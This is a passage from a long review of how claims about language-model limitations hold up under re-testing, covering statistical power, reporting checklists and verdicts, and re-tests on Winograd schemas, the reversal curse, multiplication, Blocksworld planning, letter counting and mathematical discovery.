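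Mistral 7B made such an error in one answer to Valeria's toy problem. It picked out the right three quantities but added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained a mistake. A score of zero does not distinguish the arithmetic slip in the addition from the reversed subtraction, which is a mistake about what the problem requires.

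When the 2026 team added the size of the numbers to its statistical model for the eight language models with significant changes, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of them. The effect remained for phi-2 but disappeared when the team asked it to write a short program instead of doing the sums itself. Phi-2 then scored 63.0% on the original problems and 66.6% on the changed ones, which suggests that it could usually work out which sums to do. For plain Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, a model specialised in mathematics, the team found no better explanation than Mirzadeh and colleagues' proposal that the models were repeating learned patterns. Contamination with the original problems could produce the same result.

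So the original paper's explanation may be right for a few of these models, but the evidence does not support applying it to all 25, let alone to language models in general.

### What "no significant drop" proves

A run of correct answers only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate. If a model answered all 117 audited problems correctly, and the problems were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 2.5%, or one failure in 40 problems. Several of the 117 problems may be versions of the same original, which would raise the limit. If the 117 problems gave only as much evidence as 60 independent ones, the limit would be almost 5%.

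The re-test found a drop too small to distinguish from zero, which is a weaker result than a perfect score. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves two of the 117 problems only with the irrelevant clause and four only without it, and gets the same result both times on the other 111. Its score drops by 1.7 points, and the 95% range for the true change runs from a rise of about 2 points to a drop of about 6. This result would rule out a drop close to GPT-4o's original 32 points, but it would not show that irrelevant clauses have no effect.

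The re-analysis of names and numbers shows how misleading the word "significant" can be. Plain Llama 3 8B fell by 7.6 points, which the team counted as significant, while the instruction-tuned version fell by 7.1 points, which they did not. These drops are too similar to conclude that new numbers affect one version and not the other. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, which fell by 3.4 points, the 95% range for the effect runs from cutting the odds of success by more than four fifths to raising them by almost a third. For the 12 of the 20 models that showed no significant change, the test therefore could not determine whether there was an effect, partly because each model had answered only 100 original problems, once each.

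To show that a drop is negligible, a tester must decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then check that the whole 95% range lies below that limit. If the limit were 5 points, the invented model would not pass, because its range extends to 6 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method that sets such limits beforehand. The method also compares two samples from the same model to check that it finds no difference where none exists.

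Smaller drops in accuracy take many more problems to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, a tester who uses separate problems with and without the clause needs about 430 of each. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the number is about 2,200. Using the same problems in both conditions reduces these numbers, because differences in difficulty cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same pairing for comparing two models. The March 2026 testers paired their problems, but had only 117 left after the audit. To test for a drop of two or three points, they would need many more problems with clauses that people agree are irrelevant.

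## Reporting a re-test and keeping it up to date

Claiming that "AI can now read railway timetables" because one new model passed a test repeats the mistake of claiming that AI couldn't because one old model failed. A report of a re-test therefore needs the details that many of the original studies left out.

### Wording a result so that it stays true

Suppose that a paper from March 2024 concluded that "language models fail at reading railway timetables". The example is invented, including its models and results. The researchers had asked a model called Heron 1 to answer 200 questions, such as which train would get a passenger to Leeds by noon, and it got 124 wrong. They could have written instead:

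> In March 2024, Heron 1 (version of 10 February 2024) answered 62% of 200 timetable questions wrongly (95% range: 55% to 68%). The prompt included no examples, and the model had no tools and no reasoning mode.

Iacono calls this "dated grammar". The statement includes a snapshot, a date, a configuration and a score, so no later model can make it false. The range accounts only for chance variation, not for the possibility that real timetables are harder to read than the ones in the test.

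The full wording belongs in the abstract, because many readers stop there. A title can be shorter and still be accurate, as in "Heron 1 often misreads railway timetables."

### The VERSIO-AI checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for papers that test a named language model on a practical task. They were able to check the full text of 3,052 papers for the model's settings, and only 36 of those papers reported every setting that applied.

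| What authors report | What a later reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version (item 1) | Run the same model again, or identify its successors |
| Provider, means of access and test dates (2, 3) | Work out which model a vague product name probably referred to |
| Tier, the reason for choosing it, and the declared frame (4, 5) | See whether the authors meant a small model's result to describe the best ones |
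| Comparison with people or other systems (6) | Judge whether a 20% failure rate is unusual |
| Reasoning mode and effort (7, 8) | Repeat the setting, or change it and measure the difference |
| Tools and surrounding program (9, 10) | Check whether the model or the program caused a failure |
| Prompting strategy (11) | Try a better prompt on the same model |
| Sampling settings and number of runs (12) | Estimate how much of a change is luck |
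| Match between conclusion and evidence (13) | See how far the authors think the result extends |

The declared frame is the group of models that a paper presents its result as describing, such as the frontier or a particular tier. A paper would fail this item if it tested only GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and presented the result as one about the frontier.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks the exact version, a suitable frame or, for models that have a reasoning mode, its status. They estimate that two sentences would usually cover all three. Their separate specification calls for rejection if the version or test date is missing, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Journals would do well to require the date too. It matters most for chat products that display only a general name, where it may be the only clue to which model the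 company was running.

A paper can satisfy all 13 items and still report a bad test. It meets the prompting item by describing its prompt accurately, even if the prompt is poor, and no item covers whether each question has one defensible answer. A tester could therefore rerun the ambiguous problems from the GSM-Symbolic dispute and still pass the checklist.

A report can also leave out some of the tester's runs. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends disclosing whether testers ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting the results. Otherwise, a tester could try five versions and publish only the result for the one that failed.

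### Iacono's six practices

VERSIO-AI describes a test as it stood at publication. Iacono's six practices also cover what authors do afterwards.

Authors first state what kind of claim they are making, so later readers can judge whether a new model could affect it. They publish "Model Facts", a record of the version, dates, prompts and settings needed to repeat the run. When a journal accepts the paper, they add a dated note listing the models released since testing ended and the conclusions those models might change. Readers then know which results were already in doubt at publication, even if nobody could rerun the tests.

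For claims that are important and likely to change, authors choose a small set of cases in advance and run them on a successor model. Iacono calls this a sentinel bridge, and it gives readers an early sign of whether the conclusion still stands. Authors keep the original analysis and publish the new results as a separate dated version, so readers can see what changed, including any results that went against the authors. They also word each claim to show the date it applies to, and name the event or date that will prompt the next check. If that date passes without an update, readers know the claim needs checking.

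Iacono applied these practices to the audit itself, but the audit relied on GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT, which did not show the exact version or where each request went. Companies sometimes redirect requests. Anthropic, for example, sent some requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 when they triggered its safeguards. When the version cannot be confirmed, a report should list it as "unknown".

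### Choosing a verdict

Once the tester has set a standard, meaning the failure rate that would count as success, five verdicts cover most results.

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| No longer holds under the original conditions | The new model meets the standard with the original prompt and settings |
| No longer holds, but only with reasoning mode or tools | The new model meets the standard with this help and misses it without |
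| Holds at a lower rate | The new model misses the standard even with help, but fails clearly less often than the old one |
| Still holds | The new model misses the standard, and any improvement is too small to matter |
| The original test was faulty | The old model also succeeds once the tester corrects the questions, instructions or marking |

It makes sense to check the test for faults first, because the other verdicts assume a sound test. If only some questions are faulty, the tester can remove them and base the verdict on the rest. In the GSM-Symbolic re-test, this gives a verdict of "faulty" for the claim that GPT-4o could not ignore irrelevant clauses. That verdict is provisional because language models chose which problems to remove.

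If a newer model succeeds only with tools, the tester should give the old model the same tools. Some of the models that failed Apple's Tower of Hanoi test could already write a program that solved the puzzle, so a newer model doing the same is not evidence of improvement. If the results are too imprecise to choose between "holds at a lower rate" and "still holds", the report should say so.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sorted findings by a different rule. They re-tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models and fitted a trend to each:

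e = size of the effect in September 2026 ÷ size in the original paper

A finding counted as expired if e was 0.2 or less. Of the findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. One that had strengthened was the tendency of models to prefer their own work when they judge it against other models' work. A report form therefore needs a sixth verdict for problems that have grown.

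The ratio measures how far an effect has faded, but not whether a model is good enough to use. If a failure rate fell from 60% to 12%, the finding would count as expired, though the model would still fail about one time in eight. Because the trend combines many models, a finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in some of them.

### A completed report

The form below reports a re-test of the invented timetable claim.

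| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Language models fail at reading railway timetables" (March 2024) |
| Original result | Heron 1, version of 10 February 2024: 124 of 200 wrong (62%) |
| Standard, set in advance | The whole 95% range for the failure rate lies below 5% |
| Models and dates | The same version of Heron 1, and Heron 4, version of 15 September 2026; both run through the developer's API on 5–9 October 2026 |
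| Questions | The 200 originals and 200 new, unpublished ones; two people answered all 400 without seeing the key and agreed with it |
| Settings | Original prompt, default sampling, no tools, five runs per question; Heron 4 with reasoning off and on |
| Failures on new questions | Heron 1: 62% (57% to 67%). Heron 4, reasoning off: 20% (16% to 24%). Heron 4, reasoning on: 1.5% (0.5% to 3%) |
| Failures on original questions | 61%, 18% and 1% in the same order |
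| Verdict | No longer holds, but only with reasoning mode |
| Limits | One developer's models, English timetables, no comparison with people |
| Other runs | None unreported |
| Archive | Prompts, original questions, all answers and marking code are public; new questions withheld until the next check |
| Next check | Release of Heron 5, a change to the reasoning mode, or 1 October 2027 |

Heron 1's 61% on the original questions is close to the published 62%, which suggests that the tester reproduced the original conditions. The similar scores on the new questions make it unlikely that Heron 4 had memorised the answers. Heron 1 has no reasoning mode, so the results can't show how much of the final gain came from the newer model and how much from its reasoning mode.

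### Which claims to run again, and who pays

Few claims need a full re-test after every model release. Iacono suggests that the effort spent on re-testing a claim should depend on how likely it is to change, how much is at stake and how widely its authors mean it to apply. A claim that hospitals use when choosing software deserves a check before a claim about a puzzle, even if the puzzle is more famous.

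A small set of questions can show whether a full run is worthwhile. If Heron 5 answered 30 new timetable questions without a mistake, the tester could rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence. That would show that the original 62% no longer applied, but not that the model met the 5% standard. Like the questions for a full re-test, the set should include old successes as well as old failures. Iacono leaves open whether such small sets predict the results of full reruns.

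The cost of a re-test depends mostly on the kind of study. The timetable re-test needed 6,000 answers (400 questions, five runs and three conditions). At 2,000 tokens per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that comes to $120, and paying people to check the questions would cost far more. Repeating a trial like the one by Bean and colleagues would mean recruiting more than a thousand people.

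Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to explicitly fund access to models. Without that money, they argue, independent academics may have to test the older models that companies offer free, while a few well-funded laboratories with ties to the industry test the best ones. Developers could also subsidise access, they note, though researchers would then depend on the companies whose products they were testing. They do not estimate how much either measure would narrow the gap.

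### What to save before a model disappears

Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can study only what testers saved. Someone can still correct a marking error years later, but only if the questions, prompts, settings and marking code were saved along with the answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not publish their test problems containing irrelevant clauses, so later testers had to write substitutes.

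In the last weeks before the old model is retired, testers should also run it on new questions and with the best settings now available, because later comparisons will need those scores.

Publishing all the questions would allow future models to be trained on them. *Evaluation Cards* mentions two partial remedies, canaries and cryptographic commitments. A canary is a distinctive string of characters that testers put in a file so that developers can find it and exclude the file from training. To make a commitment, testers can publish a short code computed from the hidden questions. Once they release the questions, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the questions haven't changed.

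### Trials with a replaceable model

Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers running a medical trial could either commit to the newest model available when they register the trial's plan or treat the model as a replaceable part. In the second case, they would study a way of working, such as doctors consulting an AI system before making a diagnosis. They would state in the plan when a new model may replace the old one and which safety checks it must pass first.

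Replacing the model during a trial makes the estimate for each model less precise. If a trial with 1,200 participants in two equal groups uses three models in turn, the comparison for each model uses a third of the participants, and its standard error is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with a single model. The researchers should also compare each model's users with control participants from the same months, because the web searches and other tools that the control group uses may be improving too. The design is better suited to testing whether a way of working helps patients than to measuring a particular model's accuracy.

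### Speed and care

Constant re-testing could reward people who publish first over people who check their questions. For example, someone who reran the unaudited GSM-Symbolic problems after every model release would have produced up-to-date results that all had the same fault.

Slow publication also risks reporting results that are already out of date. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, points out that Queen and Zou put their paper straight online, and argues that months of peer review would probably have made its findings stale. This is a good argument for publishing scores quickly, but a weaker one for rushing the questions and marking rules, which a new release does not make obsolete. Testers can check those thoroughly once and then reuse them for quick runs. Iacono similarly proposes dated preprints for current results and journal review for conclusions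 that authors expect to last.

### Whether the proposals help

As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have adopted VERSIO-AI. The checklist is still a draft, which Gringras and Salahshoor opened to 60 days of comments in September. Existing standards for medical studies already require authors to identify the model, but many randomised trials still leave the version out of their titles and abstracts, so a lack of rules may not be the main obstacle. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think journals could solve the problem by enforcing these standards at submission.

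Nobody has shown that either proposal improves readers' judgement. Gringras and Salahshoor studied what papers report, not what readers conclude from them, and Iacono has not tested whether the six practices lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving doctors the same study with either a general or a dated conclusion and asking how well they expect a current model to do. Dated wording might mislead some doctors if they assumed that any newer model must have overcome the problem.

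Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. The repeat audit could show whether reporting has improved, but they acknowledge that they would need a separate study to tell whether the checklist caused any improvement.

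## What re-tests show about reasoning, planning and arithmetic

Six well-known limitation claims concern reasoning, planning and arithmetic. The claim about pronouns stopped being true in 2019, and most of the claim about planning has stopped being true since 2024. Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the claim that models can only recombine what they have read, unless that claim is worded too loosely for any result to disprove it. No re-test on a 2026 frontier model has been found for the other three claims, which concern reversed facts, long multiplication and counting letters, so it is unknown whether they still hold.

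### Pronouns in Winograd schemas

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", most readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with such pairs, which he named Winograd schemas after an example in a 1972 thesis by Terry Winograd. The program gets one sentence from each pair, picked at random, and has to choose which of the two nouns the pronoun refers to. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque expected that a machine would need common-sense knowledge, in this case about sizes and containers, to do much better.

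Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the history of the test in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. Scores on a standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Bowman's comparison of BERT (slightly below chance) with DeBERTa (96%) on common-sense puzzles also uses Winograd schemas.

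The systems that scored above 90% were large pretrained models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on problems of this kind. They had no tools or reasoning mode, so the improvement came from size and training.

The claim that models cannot resolve these pronouns has therefore been false since 2019. It is harder to judge whether earlier models failed because they lacked common sense. Kocijan and colleagues reject the inference that later models have common sense because they can solve the schemas, which they write is "not a surrogate for the ability to do commonsense reasoning". Two of them, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test.

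Other researchers had warned the test's creators about its limits long before machines passed it, which suggests that the creators did not simply raise their standard afterwards. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The creators also found it hard to check whether a schema met their own rules. One rule excludes sentences that a program could solve by noting which words often occur together, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast". An early paper on the test suggested using Google to check this, but Google can give different users different results, and the pages it searches keep changing. A model trained on much of the web can also pick up associations that the writer of a schema would never notice.

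Failing this test is more informative than passing it. People with ordinary common sense get nearly every sentence right, so BERT's chance-level score was good evidence that it lacked something, but DeBERTa could have reached 96% without using common sense. No score for a 2026 model on the original sentences has turned up, and they would be a poor test now because they have been on the web for so long. Davis wrote another 60 schemas in 2015 and had not published them by 2022. Those would be a better test if they are still private.

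### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn that "B is A". The strongest evidence comes from tests using facts about invented people. GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which its training data mentioned the two.

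"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts always had the name first and another 30 always had the description first, each in many different wordings. The paper then tested whether the model could give the description when asked about the name, and the name when asked about the description.

| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
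|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training facts put the name first, GPT-3 also gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so training had no detectable effect in the reverse direction. The result was the same for GPT-3 models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters, and for Meta's Llama. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, to show the models that such statements can be reversed, did not change the result.

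GPT-4 named a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time. The second set of questions covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, so on those pairs the comparison is between 100% and 33%. GPT-4 also had ten tries at each question and needed only one success, which raised the 33% figure. On the other hand, OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which would have lowered it. Llama base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

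These results all concern recall from training. The models tested did not learn "B is A" from text that only says "A is B", but GPT-4 can easily infer "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt. The broader claim that language models cannot work out that B is A was therefore already false in 2023.

Later work supports the view that the training method causes the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained with a different objective. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact in the backward version so that "Daphne Barrington" did not become "Barrington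 Daphne". This method gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

Golovneva and colleagues also explain why more text does not solve the problem. Most facts are rarely mentioned, so even a training set as large as the internet will contain many of them in only one order.

The proposed cause has held up well, but no re-test on a 2026 model has turned up, and developers may have changed their training in ways they have not published. A reasoning mode could also hide the problem. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son could list famous actors, recall each one's mother and stop at the match. A model with web search could look the name up. In both cases, the model could answer correctly without having learned the fact in both directions. A good re-test would fine-tune a current model on new invented facts, then ask about them with search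 off, first without the reasoning mode and then with it.

### Multiplying long numbers

A multiplication prompt contains everything the model needs except the method, which children learn in school. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplying numbers of up to five digits. When multiplying two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT was right 55% of the time and GPT-4 59%. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the largest problems.

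Dziri and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that models match pieces of a problem to calculations they saw in training, without learning the general method. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly all those up to a certain size. It solved new problems of the sizes it had trained on almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out working gave the same result. They also continued training long after the scores had stopped improving, which cost about $90,000 and did not help.

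The digits that models got right fit this explanation. In 487 × 263 = 128,081, the last digit depends only on 7 × 3, and the first follows from the rough size of the answer. Models learned such shortcuts, so they could get the first and last digits right even when the answer was wrong.

The second proposed cause is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability c, and the steps are independent, then

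chance that all n steps are right = cⁿ

Long multiplication of two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, so GPT-4's 59% accuracy would correspond to a chance of c ≈ 0.943 of getting each product right. Two five-digit numbers take 25 products, so the predicted accuracy falls to 23%. GPT-4 did much worse than that on the largest sizes. The estimate is rough because it ignores carrying and assumes the model follows the school method, but it suggests that a constant error rate per product does not explain the whole decline. Apple's Tower of Hanoi results showed a similar pattern.

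The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass does not explain the errors either. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, the class of problems that this limit does not rule out. A fixed number of layers might therefore be enough in principle, but GPT-4 had evidently not learned to do it.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that telling a model to work step by step cannot overcome the problem, because the model still produces its answer one token at a time. This prediction covers a whole class of models, and results on other tasks now count against it. Meyerson and colleagues built a system around GPT-4.1 mini that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error. Reasoning models have also learned to write long, correct plans for moving blocks, without such a system.

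Neither result is about multiplication, and no test of a 2026 model on the same multiplication problems has turned up. As with the Tower of Hanoi, letting the model use code would test a different claim. A test without code would be one of the easiest re-tests to run, because a program can mark every answer and there are about 8 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so hardly any randomly chosen pair will have appeared in the training data. Until someone publishes such a test, the evidence shows only that the claim was true of GPT-4 in 2023 and that one of its proposed causes was too general.

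### Planning with blocks

Planning has the best series of re-tests of the six, because the researchers who made the original claim kept giving the same problems to new models. Their test, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), includes 600 problems from Blocksworld, a classic exercise in AI. The model has to list the actions that turn one arrangement of blocks into another, moving one block at a time and only if nothing is on top of it.

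In one example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four actions: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the red one. GPT-4's plan had six, because it also unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one. The answer still counted as correct, since a program checks only that a plan obeys the rules and reaches the goal.

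PlanBench also contains a disguised version, in which misleading words or random strings replace terms such as "block" and "stack". The underlying problem is identical, and conventional planning software solves it just as easily.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported the early scores. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) added newer models, including o1-preview, the first released version of OpenAI's o1. The problems have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 actions. In this table, the scores for disguised problems are for those disguised with misleading words.

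| Model | Plain Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The researchers concluded that models before o1 relied on "approximate retrieval", which means producing something similar to text they had seen. The disguised version is their best evidence, because a model that worked through the rules would not need familiar words. Telling models what the disguised words stood for should have closed most of the gap, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems.

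Another piece of their evidence is weaker. When they took problems that an instruction-tuned GPT-3 had solved and replaced the example plan in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell. But as with Marcus's prompts, when problems are chosen because the model got them right, some results will get worse after any change.

Up to Llama 3.1, models had improved almost entirely on the plain version. o1-preview also scored much higher on the disguised version, and Valmeekam and colleagues accepted that it was a new kind of model, which they called an approximate reasoner. But it solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with 6 to 20 blocks. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and produced a complete but useless plan for 54. It cost $42.12 per 100 problems, while a conventional planner solved every problem on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for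 each.

### Larger towers and newer models

The most informative re-test uses much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new Blocksworld tasks, which have up to 477 blocks and sometimes need more than 1,000 actions. They also made a disguised version in which random strings replace all the names. They gave the models no tools and checked every plan with a program. They have since added models from 2026.

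| Model | Plain tasks solved (of 45) | Disguised tasks solved (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best conventional planner | 29 | 29 |

With only 45 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner could be due to chance, but the improvement since GPT-3.5 could not. Across eight kinds of planning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks. The best planner solved 234, with 30 minutes and a single processor for each task.

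Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This method always works and needs little planning ahead, so a model can solve huge problems with it if it keeps track of where each block is. The model also regularly recognised Blocksworld in its reasoning from the puzzle's structure, even with every name replaced, so it may have drawn on what it had read about the puzzle. But it never recognised four other kinds of task with the names replaced, and in each kind it solved only one to four fewer tasks than with the original names. Familiarity therefore can't account for most of its success.

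Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested this at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In their main problems, the model has to take one block from each of several towers and stack these blocks in a given order. The bottom block of the new stack is already on the table, so the shortest plan has a simple formula:

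actions = 2 × (blocks lying on top of the wanted ones) + 2 × (wanted blocks − 1)

If three wanted blocks have four, two and five others on top of them, the minimum is 2 × 11 + 2 × 2 = 26 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 wanted blocks. The task became somewhat harder when it was recast as an abstract graph puzzle, and the model began to fail occasionally at the equivalent of around 90 wanted blocks.

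The evidence that Gemini 3 Pro can plan is much stronger than the evidence that it plans efficiently. Bohnet and colleagues write that whenever the model succeeds, its plan is the shortest possible. But they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and found a shortest plan for 21%, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. When each tower contained two wanted blocks, the success rate stayed the same, but the model found a shortest plan for only 10% of problems, and its typical plan was 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

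### What made the difference in planning

Training models to reason in writing seems to have mattered more than size. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when told to write out its steps, solved 92% of a set of plain Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% of the disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with only 32 billion parameters, did very well on both, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each disguised puzzle it solved. Telling an ordinary model to write out its steps was evidently not enough, and neither was training on planning problems alone. GPT-3 solved only about 20% of PlanBench's plain problems even after Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned it on a thousand others.

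In a 2026 result on PlanBench's disguised problems, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% but GPT-5.4 scored only 33.3%, less than o1-preview scored in 2024 (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*). The most likely explanation for GPT-5.4's low score is a difference in settings. On four PlanBench tasks, it averaged about 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged 76.6%. Such a gap could easily arise if GPT-5.4 had its reasoning mode off. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests models on pictures of mazes, GPT-5.5 solved 15% with reasoning off and 92% with a low level of reasoning, and GPT-5.4 improved almost as much.

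La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to mark the plans. When it marked GPT-5.4's answers to the disguised problems three times, the scores differed by up to six points, which is too little to explain the gap.

La Malfa and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with a planning program. The model only translated each problem into a formal language, the program did the planning, and the score rose to 100%.

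The maze results also show that a reasoning mode does not help every model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4% with or without it, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 6% without it and 2% with it.

On PlanBench's small problems, the claim no longer holds for models with a reasoning mode. On the largest problems, models fail less often than before, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 11 of the 45 plain tasks. No scores were found for the frontier models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The later scores also cover only solvable problems, so they don't show whether models have become better at recognising impossible ones.

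Approximate retrieval remains a good explanation of how GPT-3 and GPT-4 perform. If a model relies on it, disguising a problem should ruin the model's performance, but this no longer happens with the best Gemini models. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are in between, and still failed many tasks they had solved with the original names.

Researchers still cite the early results. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026) states that standard language models "fail reliably on instances beyond a few blocks", citing studies from 2023 and 2024. If "standard" excludes reasoning models, the claim has some support, since GPT-4.1 solved three of 45 large tasks. It is far from true of the best models of July 2026.

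### Counting letters

Many chatbots used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) asked GPT-4o to count the r's in each of 7,790 English words and found that it often failed.

The usual explanation is that models receive tokens, not letters. A program might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" and give the model a number for each piece. The model can count the r's only if it has learned from other text how each piece is spelled. On this account, the failure is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because the letters it is asked to count are not in its input.

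*CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in words, provides mixed evidence on whether tokenization explains errors in counting letters. Counting accuracy depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and only weakly on how the word was split into tokens. If the split were the main obstacle, it should have mattered more. But accuracy also fell as the token containing the letter got longer, which fits the explanation. Tokens may well make the task harder for every word, however it is split, with counting as a second difficulty.

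The most recent measurements come from small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing when counting letters in words. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost every time, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. A model that counted letters from an incorrect spelling would still give higher answers for words with more of the letter. These models seem not to have been counting, so the token explanation does not fully account for their errors.

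The April 2026 paper summarises this as "LLMs are unreliable at character counting" and calls the models relatively recent. All three model families date from 2024, and the two models the paper examines most closely have about 3 billion parameters, so the result supports a claim about small models from that year.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers published a month earlier, says models could not count the r's "until recently", which implies that newer models can. This may be right, but one famous word is weak evidence, because developers could have trained their models on that question. We found no letter-counting tests of 2026 frontier models that used fresh words.

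A reasoning mode would probably help a model count letters, because writing out "s, t, r, a, w" makes each letter a separate token and lets the model keep a running total. A model with tools could count the letters with one line of code. A re-test should therefore report results with reasoning off, with reasoning on and with tools, and use words that aren't already well-known test examples.

### Whether models only recombine known results

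The broadest of the six claims is that language models can only recombine what they have read. It grew out of explanations for particular failures rather than from a single experiment. Dziri and colleagues argued that models solve multi-step problems by matching pieces seen in training, and Valmeekam and colleagues argued that models before o1 were approximate retrievers. In a February 2026 survey, Song and colleagues still cited studies whose authors argued that next-token training favors pattern completion over deliberate reasoning.

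Open problems in mathematics are a good test because a model can't have read a solution that nobody had found. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

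Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts after a day because of a sign error. But about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), so such errors cannot explain the results as a whole.

If "recombine" means that a model can only repeat solutions from its training data, the claim is false. A few of the 372 problems may have had a forgotten solution in the literature, but that does not plausibly explain hundreds of them, or the Riemann hypothesis. Dziri and colleagues made a subtler claim, that models can assemble familiar steps but fail when a complex problem requires an unfamiliar arrangement of them. Proofs of long-open problems require such arrangements, so this claim does not hold as a general limit on language models either.

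A third meaning is that every new proof rearranges known ideas. That may be true, but it is also true of most human proofs, and no result from a model could be evidence against it.

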